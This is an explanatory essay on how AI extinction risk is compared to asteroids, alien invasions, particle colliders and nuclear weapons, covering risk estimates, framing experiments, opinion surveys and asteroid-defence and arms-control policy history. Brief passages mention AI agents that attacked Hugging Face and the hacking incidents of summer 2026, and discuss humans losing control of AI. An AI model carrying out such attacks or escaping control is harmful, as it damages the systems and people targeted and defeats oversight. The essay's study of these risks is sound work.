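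It doesn't answer those who think the 10% is invented. Talking Points Memo describes AI researchers introducing themselves by their odds of doom and asks where the numbers come from. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the 0.38% is probably closer to the truth, said in the Irish Times that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure includes every human life until the Sun burns out, but the hazard is just "AI", a word he considers far too vague for the purpose. The physicists at Los Alamos could check their hazard because it was specific, the fusion of nitrogen nuclei.

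These critics are right that the figure of 800 million expected deaths is no better than the guess behind it, so it isn't a finding. But not knowing the risk isn't a reason to do nothing. Under the standard Compton wanted for the bomb, people would go ahead with AI only if they were confident that the risk was below three in a million, and someone with no idea what the risk is can't be confident of that. The critics' objection is therefore a stronger argument against a costly halt than against further investigation.

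In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben compares AI to the Large Hadron Collider, which the chemist Otto Rössler had tried to stop in court because he feared it would create black holes. Leben would ignore any danger that isn't plausible, and he suspects Rössler's wasn't. He does find extinction by AI plausible and treats it as an infinite loss, which would seem to rule out building AI. But he adds that humanity might also die out because it lacked AI to save it from some other threat. He takes the two infinite losses to cancel, which leaves only AI's ordinary benefits, and concludes that people should build it.

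The two risks cancel only because the losses are treated as infinite. With finite numbers, a 10% chance of extinction from building AI comes to 800 million expected deaths and a 1% chance from not building it comes to 80 million, so they don't cancel. Still, Leben has noticed that people who stop AI may lose a defence they turn out to need, which the table leaves out. Kent didn't have this problem with RHIC, because he could assume that nobody would die if it stayed switched off.

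Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, uses the arithmetic more modestly. Tsimerman asked him to advise a new institute that will apply mathematics to AI safety, and Gowers says he agreed because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure is about 800,000. Both numbers assume that an institute could have such an effect, which is as much a guess as the risk itself. But he is only defending the use of some mathematicians' time, and an effect a thousand times smaller than his figure would still save more than 8,000 lives in expectation.

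Gowers says he is far too uncertain to press a particular view on anyone. It bothers him that people, himself included, stop at the first argument that occurs to them, when others answered it long ago and have had replies to their answers. In January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, Gowers mainly argued that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts that among the first-layer arguments, which make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes.

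## Do such comparisons make people feel more urgency?

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of comparing AI to an asteroid or to aliens. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the same warning about AI with or without Tegmark's asteroid, then comparing how urgent the two groups think the problem is. Psychologists have run many of these framing experiments on other subjects and a few on AI, so the evidence on asteroid and alien comparisons is indirect.

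"Urgency" can also mean several things: coming to think a disaster is more likely, supporting a law to prevent it, or giving up an evening to campaign for that law. Researchers who study warnings about AI have mostly measured beliefs, support for policies, and what people say they would do.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but the crime figures were the same. Asked what Addison should do, readers of the beast version leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version leaned more towards reducing poverty and improving schools. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics rather than the metaphor.

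The effect remained in a second experiment, with 347 people, in which the two versions differed by a single word. It disappeared when 312 people only had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor. People also chose to look up further information that fitted the metaphor they had read when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor affects how people take in everything after it.

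In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) then let people choose from a list of measures, such as longer prison sentences or after-school programs. Readers of the beast version again favored enforcement more than readers of the virus version did, and hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced their choice much.

Neither paper compared the two metaphors with a neutral description of crime, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had raised support for enforcement or "virus" had lowered it. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that simply called crime a problem. In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, they found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.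 The first three experiments had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth large enough to detect one.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that opinion on crime had shifted since their early work. After accounting for that shift, they again found an effect in two new experiments. A single metaphor can probably change people's judgments, but the effect is small enough that competent researchers disagree about whether it exists.

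The choice between a beast and a virus, both alarming, changed which remedy people preferred, so even the original result isn't really about urgency. If the same holds for AI, people who picture an asteroid might not be more worried than people who picture a virus, but they might be keener on a single dramatic mission to stop it.

Surveys of the metaphors people already use can't replace an experiment. *From tools to thieves* (2025) describes a large collection of the public's metaphors for AI, which may reveal attitudes that people find hard to put into words. But someone who already fears AI is likely to choose a frightening metaphor, so a correlation between fear and frightening metaphors wouldn't show that the metaphors caused the fear.

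### Warnings about AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a one-sentence warning on a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. A grant from the Charles Koch Foundation supported the study. One group read that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Other groups read that AI could improve lives, read both sentences, or read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

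Average support for AI was 2.41 among people who read the warning and 2.50 among those who read neither sentence, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who read the warning did support AI less than those who read about its benefits, by 0.17 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the benefits group was more favourable than about 57% of the warning group. Pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the warning came with images of the evil machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

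One sentence is not much to read, and ChatGPT had not been released in 2020. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read. In the part of their study closest to a catastrophe comparison, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on severe risks from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the answers fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

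The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, although that is the danger the alien comparison is meant to convey. The articles contained far more than the nuclear comparison, so the changes can't be attributed to it. The researchers compared people's answers before and after reading, without a control group. For safety testing, they asked different questions the second time, in the same order for everyone, so the questions may explain part of the drop. The result on AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because they asked the same question both times.

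In the main experiment, 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. Calling AI an alien likewise suggests a mind, but speakers who do so also say that it is powerful and on its way, which may matter more.

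The clearest evidence on fear comes from a study by a master's student at Oxford, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the study.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in AI development. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, the hopeful one at least as much as the frightening one. Fear made people more likely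 to support regulation, and so did the belief that regulation would work. The frightening and hopeful articles each made people slightly more inclined to read more about AI risk or talk to someone about it.

The student wrote only one article of each kind, so something other than the articles' emotional tone could explain the differences, and admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. If the result on regulation holds up, though, comparing AI to an asteroid might build more support for regulation than comparing it to an equally frightening alien fleet, because NASA has shown that it can push an asteroid off course and nobody knows how to turn back the aliens.

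### What people say would move them to act

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules for AI, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would get people to act. It worked with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

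The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. By counting these picks, the team could rank all 18 messages without asking anyone to sort the full list.

Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, followed by inequality and mental health, and existential risk had the lowest average. In the results, existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups, although the paper's abstract says it came last "across all demographics".

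A ranking can't show whether any message works. Some theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had persuaded people to call their representative or none had. There was no control group, and nobody had to sign a petition or make a call. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and a single odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

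In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the jobs theme, which came first, may not produce much campaigning either.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through three years of open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, after conversations with a chatbot. Other news that month may have contributed to the rise. Searches are evidence about behaviour, but searching for a phrase takes far less commitment than joining a campaign.

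*The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war, is hard to reconcile with the view that people won't respond to warnings of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list it among the films that mobilized the public. They explain that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On that explanation, a comparison works better when it reminds people of something they have lived through, and nobody has lived through an alien landing or an asteroid impact that caused mass death.

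### Making a distant danger feel close

Psychologists call a danger psychologically distant when it seems far off in time or place, unlikely, or likely to happen only to other people. Speakers who compare AI to an approaching asteroid are presumably trying to reduce that distance. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it with a writing program. Their two experiments at the University of Michigan covered cuts to science funding and cyberattacks against satellites, but not AI risk.

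The program asks about a person's life and then starts a story in which the event happens to them. In the first experiment, for example, they learn that they must wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The person writes the rest, and the program suggests a few words whenever they pause. The researchers compared these writers with people who read a ready-made story on the same topic, and with people who used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The science experiment had 1,007 participants and the satellite experiment had 894. The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations.

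| Topic and measure | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellites: how close the issue feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The program made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed opinions on policy much more for satellites than for science funding. Feeling close to a problem doesn't guarantee support for a solution. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because people are less divided over them. However, they also changed the questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference. In the science funding experiment, the effects were larger among people who knew little about the topic.

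Unlike the program, which puts the danger in the writer's own week, an asteroid story sets it in outer space. The story may convey how large the danger is without making it feel any closer.

Large numbers of victims can also make a danger feel abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. The post reports that every story raised concern, and that stories about identifiable people raised it more than statistics did. If the same is true of extinction, a story about one family on the day an asteroid hits may frighten the public more than a figure of eight billion deaths.

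### Ranking AI with nuclear war

The most widely quoted comparison in the debate is with pandemics and nuclear war rather than asteroids or aliens. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

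In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. The group's later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, put the statement to 1,101 new participants and examined the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed.

Objectors most often said that other problems mattered more (36%). Many rejected the comparison itself. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote, and another thought it unfair to put AI on the same scale as a world crisis. Others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to say that other problems came first (43% to 28%). Of all the objectors, 23% denied AI would cause extinction, 22% said it wasn't a threat yet, and only 3% brought up science fiction.

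Rethink Priorities says comparisons with other major threats could provoke a backlash, but that its data don't show one. Someone can deny that AI is as bad as nuclear war and still be as worried about AI as before. Only about 11% of all participants made this objection, which is 36% of those who objected to the statement. Researchers would have to test the statement without the comparison to find out whether the comparison reduced support.

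Russell's comparison to an asteroid due to hit in 2069 might answer some of these objectors better. Many seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. One recalled writing a school paper on the dangers of AI in 1984. Russell's comparison is meant to counter this reasoning, and Rethink Priorities similarly suggests explaining why preparations have to begin well in advance. But nobody has tested whether the comparison changes such people's minds.

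### Why an extreme danger may not frighten people

In a September 2026 New York Times article, Broad and Metz list AI with killer asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, solar eruptions and a sudden ice age. They report that experts blame people's trouble with such threats on an innate difficulty in putting them into perspective. Their own article illustrates this difficulty when it describes the risk of a pandemic that kills most people as "low, if not zero", then cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a century, which is not low for a disaster that severe.

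Risk analyst James Hammitt says people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. For example, people drive more often than they fly, so planes seem more dangerous than cars, though planes are safer. A sense of control also matters. Hammitt says people neither understand AI nor feel in control of it, so it "generates huge social concern".

In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026), Joe Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and plentiful but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off, yet claims of a similar risk from AI cause a much weaker reaction than one might expect. He attributes this to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging how dangerous something is by how it makes us feel. The word "nuclear" makes people think of bombs and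 meltdowns, while AI makes many people think of something that helps with everyday chores.

Hammitt and Wiggins may be thinking of different things, one of a familiar chatbot whose window anyone can close, the other of a superintelligence that would be neither familiar nor under the user's control. When Hinton says that aliens have landed and speak very good English, he is trying to make the chatbot feel strange again. Wiggins doubts that bare probabilities will affect people much, and expects their feelings to change only after AI disrupts their lives, such as by causing a long power cut.

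Trippenbach and colleagues offer three more explanations. Reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by avoiding the subject or clinging to what they already believe. People also find it hard to engage with things unconnected to their own lives. Finally, they underestimate exponential growth. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square, the last square needs more than nine quintillion grains. A comparison can help people grasp the speed of change, because the date an asteroid hits or a fleet arrives is much easier to understand than a rate of growth.

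Fear of death can't be the full explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with messages about extinction, but the Oxford student's most frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk and made them slightly more willing to discuss it. However, participants in an experiment usually can't choose what they read, and people who can may avoid such messages.

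Psychology can explain excessive fear too. Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, watched the movement that warns about AI take shape at Oxford. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers now fit whatever happens into a story the movement began telling over ten years ago. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found something similar when the metaphor came first. The resemblance doesn't show that the story is wrong, since people can also hear a true story early.

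### Concern without priority

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change came second. 4% chose AI, and at least twice as many chose an asteroid, though NASA considers a deadly impact this century almost impossible. In a YouGov poll from the same period, people also rated AI below asteroids as a cause of extinction, but above an alien invasion.

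These rankings don't refute the asteroid and alien comparisons, which assume that the object is already on its way. They suggest that people find an asteroid easy to imagine, perhaps because of films and dinosaurs. They also understate public worry about AI, because each person in the Rethink Priorities poll could choose only one cause. When the group asked about AI separately, 22% thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports that American voters rated large-scale dangers from AI as more likely than AI experts did.

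People can support action without feeling much urgency. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research. But 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

Opinion looked similar two years later. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, unemployment or mental health. This was more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon's warning spread on X, so people may rank AI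 higher now.

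## What policies do the comparisons suggest, and have they shaped policy?

Even among people who accept that AI is dangerous, the comparisons suggest different policies. People who expected an asteroid would search for it and send a mission to deflect it. If they expected an alien fleet, they would want a common defense and a plan for the landing. If they feared a particle collider, they would want its builders to prove it safe before switching it on.

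### What each comparison recommends

The asteroid comparison suggests spending public money on tests that detect dangerous AI abilities and on an alignment method that every country could use. The alien fleet comparison suggests making a pact between rivals and preparing to live alongside something more capable than people. The collider comparison suggests requiring companies to show that a system is safe enough before they run it, perhaps by a standard as strict as Huw Price's.

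These policies can conflict. A government that compares AI to an asteroid would pay researchers to hurry, while one that compares it to a collider would tell some of the same researchers to wait. Comparing AI to an alien fleet could even encourage a race, because countries that expect an invasion build up their forces, and for AI that might mean building more powerful AI.

| Comparison | Policy it suggests for AI | What it leaves out |
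|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Tests for dangerous abilities, and shared research on alignment | Companies build the danger and profit from it |
| Alien fleet | A pact between rivals, and preparation for superior AI | People decide what the newcomers will be like, and some people will own them |
| Collider | Proof of safety before a system runs | Millions of people already use weaker versions of the machine |

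All three stories are about a future disaster, so they leave out people AI has already harmed, such as workers who have lost jobs to it and people whom a biased system has turned down for a loan. They also leave out liability. Nobody owns an asteroid, and the feared collider either destroys the Earth, leaving nobody to sue, or does no damage. AI can do a great deal of damage short of extinction, and its makers will still be around to pay for it.

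### Fifty-five analogies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI. He sorted them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a demon), how it works (an evolutionary process, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), how people use it (a judge, a weapon), and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of existential risk).

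The list includes aliens but not asteroids. The entry for aliens directs officials' attention to inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. It is about the strangeness of an alien mind, whereas Hawking and his co-authors were thinking of aliens who announce that they are coming. The list also includes nuclear weapons, as a reason to think about races between states and the spread of dangerous technology.

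Maas describes five stages at which an analogy can affect policy. It can influence what people invent. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists came to treat computers as aids to human thought, which held back research on artificial intelligence. An analogy can also affect which scholars study a technology and whether officials take up a problem at all. Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers drew attention by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but this approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

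Once officials start work on a policy, an analogy can make some remedies look natural. The US military called the internet "cyberspace", another domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Analogies can also shape policy at the last stage, in legislatures and courts. American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may share some of that protection, but if they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker may be liable for it. The asteroid and alien analogies don't address this question of liability.

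Most of this evidence is historical, so it is hard to say how much the analogies mattered. The US military, for example, had reasons to want a larger role in cybersecurity regardless of what it called the internet. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment that described crime as either a beast or a virus, but other researchers have since failed to reproduce its result.

His advice is sensible even if the effects are small. He wants officials to ask which features of AI a comparison emphasizes and which it hides, what else they could have compared AI to, and which institutions would end up in charge. He doesn't recommend a best metaphor. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives his example of AI as a consumer product. That comparison suggests using product safety law, which may overlook dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, such as the hacking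 incidents of summer 2026. An official who asked the same questions about the asteroid comparison would notice that it emphasizes the scale of the danger, hides the role of AI's builders, and treats the problem as one for scientists, when courts and competition authorities might also have a part in it.

### A source with a history

Unlike an alien invasion, nuclear weapons are a danger people have been trying to control for eighty years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that experience.

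The history of nuclear arms control suggests that a common threat may not be enough to unite rivals. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organization would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, so the plan didn't fail because people doubted the danger. The superpowers did later agree to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose account Hatz summarizes, this became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what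 stability would mean.

Toby Ord takes a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its tight security. He expects that the key ideas behind a very powerful AI system would also leak and that rivals would stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety work just before the system is built, which is when some people propose doing it. Russell's asteroid due in 2069 also supports starting early, but that comparison doesn't involve leaks.

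The nuclear industry has also had to answer questions that the imagined catastrophes leave open. Nuclear safety regulators require operators to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Some researchers call this principle affirmative safety and want to apply it to AI. The collider's builders faced a similar demand, but nuclear regulators have long experience of enforcing theirs. Nuclear liability law typically makes a plant's operator liable for accidents, limits the amount, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

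The nuclear comparison fails in several ways. Inspectors can track uranium, a physical material, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can copy them. Some researchers would control advanced chips instead, because only a few companies supply them, but chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect. Governments ran the early nuclear projects, while private companies lead in AI. No AI disaster has produced the agreement about the danger that followed Hiroshima. For such reasons, most analyses of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, stress the analogy's limits.

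Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive too, since it helps to know that a policy that worked for uranium won't work for software. She is right, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, it is hard to see how the analogy could fail. The 43 works are also a poor guide to how many researchers find the analogy useful, because she included only those that draw on the nuclear domain and make recommendations from it. And there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can tell which of its outcomes were due to luck. Even with these limits, the nuclear analogy gives officials a record of what governments did under pressure, while an asteroid story can only illustrate what governments ought to do.

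### How warnings about asteroids became policy

Asteroids have a real policy history as well, and it went more slowly than Tegmark's thought experiment would lead you to expect.

After research by Luis and Walter Alvarez in the early 1980s tied the extinction of the dinosaurs to an impact, scientists paid more attention to the risk of another. Congress asked NASA for a study, and Morrison (1992) reported on the resulting workshop. According to NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, a summary of the workshop's conclusions, the greatest risk came from objects more than a kilometre across, and a search would generally find them at least several decades before they hit. Participants proposed a network of six new telescopes, which was never built. It would have cost about $50 million, plus $10 to $15 million a year to run, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA’s NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS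 PROGRAM*, a history by NASA staff.

The proposal had little support outside one congressional committee. Morrison (2002) reminded that committee of this ten years later, in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* attributes the lack of support to a "giggle factor", because death by asteroid sounded like something from a film.

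In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter. Some left scars in its atmosphere larger than Earth, according to Astronomy (2025). That same week, Congress asked for a ten-year search, as Morrison recalled in a letter to a colleague. A NASA committee planned the search, but NASA effectively rejected its recommendations in 1995. The search became official policy only in 1998, a few months before *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out. Astronomers mostly had to search with older telescopes they had refurbished. In 2005, Congress added a much harder target for smaller objects.

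| Size of object | Target | Result | NASA's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 kilometre | Find 90% within ten years of 1998 | Reached at the end of 2010 | 874 found, about 50 left |
| Over 140 metres | Find 90% by 2020 | Missed | 11,373 found, about 14,000 left |

By this count, astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe, up from some 20% in 1998, and about 45% of those over 140 metres across. Other estimates for the smaller asteroids are lower. NASA's Kelly Fast said about 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), and ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* gives about 30%, though for a different size range, 100 to 300 metres. All these percentages depend on estimates of how many asteroids exist.

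Laws on finding asteroids were easier to obtain than funding for the search. NASA spent only $3 to $5 million a year on it until about 2010. The first large increases came when the agency was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. By 2023, the United States was spending about $138 million a year on planetary defense, most of it on new space missions.

NASA now plans to meet the 2005 target with NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. Budget constraints have raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The telescope will need 10 to 12 years to meet the target, about two decades late. In a letter, Senator Kelly's office (2026) asked for at least $320 million for the telescope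 in the 2026 budget. The White House requested $266.3 million and Congress provided $300 million, or 1.2% of NASA's regular budget, according to Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026).

The NASA Office of Inspector General found that in May 2025 only one full-time civil servant, with help from one contractor, was overseeing the agency's planetary defense office. Yet six in ten Americans say watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Public support hasn't produced a large institution, even for a danger that nearly everyone accepts.

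The joint deflection effort that the asteroid comparison assumes is less developed than the search for asteroids. Even after the scare over 2024 YR4, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) still pointed out the need for international agreements that countries could put into practice, in *Enabling planetary defense*.

### Bombs against asteroids

Mellor (2007) argues in *Colliding Worlds* that asteroid research helped make war in space look legitimate.

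There is good evidence that weapons scientists took an interest in asteroid defense. Edward Teller, who led the development of the American hydrogen bomb, urged attendees at a meeting at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to consider building large new nuclear weapons and putting them into orbit to protect the planet. Some of the Russian weapons designers there supported him. The geophysicist Jay Melosh told the Center for Public Integrity that it was bizarre to see the two sides willing to work together "to build the biggest bombs ever". The Cold War had ended, so designers on both sides had an obvious interest in finding a new threat to build weapons against.

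The astronomer Carl Sagan feared the opposite danger, that a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. He wanted to put off building such defenses until people could handle the responsibility. But Morrison recalls in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that Sagan and Teller, bitter opponents on nuclear policy, both wanted to begin with a survey of dangerous asteroids.

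A defender of the program can point out that Congress paid for a survey, which cost very little, found most of the large objects, and can't be used as a weapon. When NASA finally tested a deflection method, in the DART mission, it used a collision rather than a bomb. These points defend the survey well, but they don't refute Mellor. Even if a threat is real and searching for it is worthwhile, weapons designers can still use the threat to argue for weapons.

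Tegmark describes an argument like Teller's in the AI industry. He says that he has known the heads of the big AI companies for years, and that they usually tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely", as he put it in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. If his account is accurate, they treat the danger as a reason to build superintelligence themselves. Policymakers who hear a frightening comparison from someone in the industry should therefore ask which policy the speaker wants it to support.

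### What the precedent implies for AI

The asteroid search supports the case for modest, early work on AI safety. Congress asked astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids without first settling whether an impact was likely this century. Astronomers found nearly all of the most dangerous ones in twelve years for around $50 million, and none of those known today is on course to hit Earth.

AI researchers can't expect such a clear result. NASA counts the asteroids in one part of the sky and estimates the total, so it knows roughly how many it has missed, but nobody can say what share of an AI model's dangerous abilities a set of tests has found. Congress could also set NASA a legal target of finding 90% of objects over 140 metres, and auditors could later check whether it had complied, whereas a law telling a company to make its AI 90% safe would mean very little.

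The history also gives reason to doubt that one shocking event will bring about good policy. The comet's collision with Jupiter led to a request to NASA within days, but the search took another four years to become policy, and funding took much longer. The hacking incidents of 2026 may have a similar effect on AI policy, and they did real damage, whereas the comet did none on Earth. But it took 18 years after the 1992 report to reach the first target, even though no company or country stood to lose from finding asteroids. AI companies and governments have a great deal to lose from restrictions, and many researchers expect superintelligence in less than 18 years.

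### Voicing a comparison and changing a decision

In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and other public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that it can be developed safely. Tegmark explained the demand to The World the following week, saying that building a new, smarter species was "sort of equivalent to letting us get invaded by aliens from space" and that everyone should have a say in it, instead of a few "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco". Asked whether people could just pull the plug, he answered that nobody could do that to an invading space fleet either.

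Hawking and his co-authors had used the alien comparison to urge people to prepare for AI's arrival. Tegmark used it to argue that the public should decide whether AI should arrive at all. This argument fits AI better than aliens, because people couldn't choose whether aliens came.

But the interview shows only that he made the comparison. It couldn't have persuaded the signatories to sign, because they already had. When the interviewer asked whether regulation was still possible, he cited a real case, human cloning, instead of aliens. He said cloning could have been very profitable, but scientists and the public found it disgusting and it was eventually banned. This is useful evidence that people can refuse a lucrative technology, but weaker evidence about AI, because a country that gives up cloning loses little to a rival that carries on.

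In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The timing doesn't show whether the comparisons influenced them. Amodei's country of geniuses and Hinton's aliens had been in circulation for months or years, but the hacking incidents had also come to light that summer, and they are a reason for caution whether or not anyone finds aliens a good analogy.

A law's content doesn't show whether a comparison influenced it, either. A legislature that required AI companies to prove their systems safe might have got the idea from colliders, but it might equally have got it from nuclear power stations or the rules for new medicines. Better evidence would be an official giving the comparison as a reason for the law, or a draft changing after someone raised the comparison in a hearing.

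Comparisons with existing institutions are easier to trace. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body like the IAEA for superintelligence, and others have called for a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI. The European Union has gone beyond proposals and passed a law, the AI Act, which Hatz lists among the initiatives that draw on frameworks such as product safety law. In that case, a comparison with ordinary manufactured goods seems to have influenced binding rules.

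## Why do critics say that speculative catastrophe distracts from present harms?

Comparisons with asteroids, alien fleets and colliders leave out the people AI has already harmed. Many researchers who study those people think the omission is itself harmful. They argue that discussing existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction argument.

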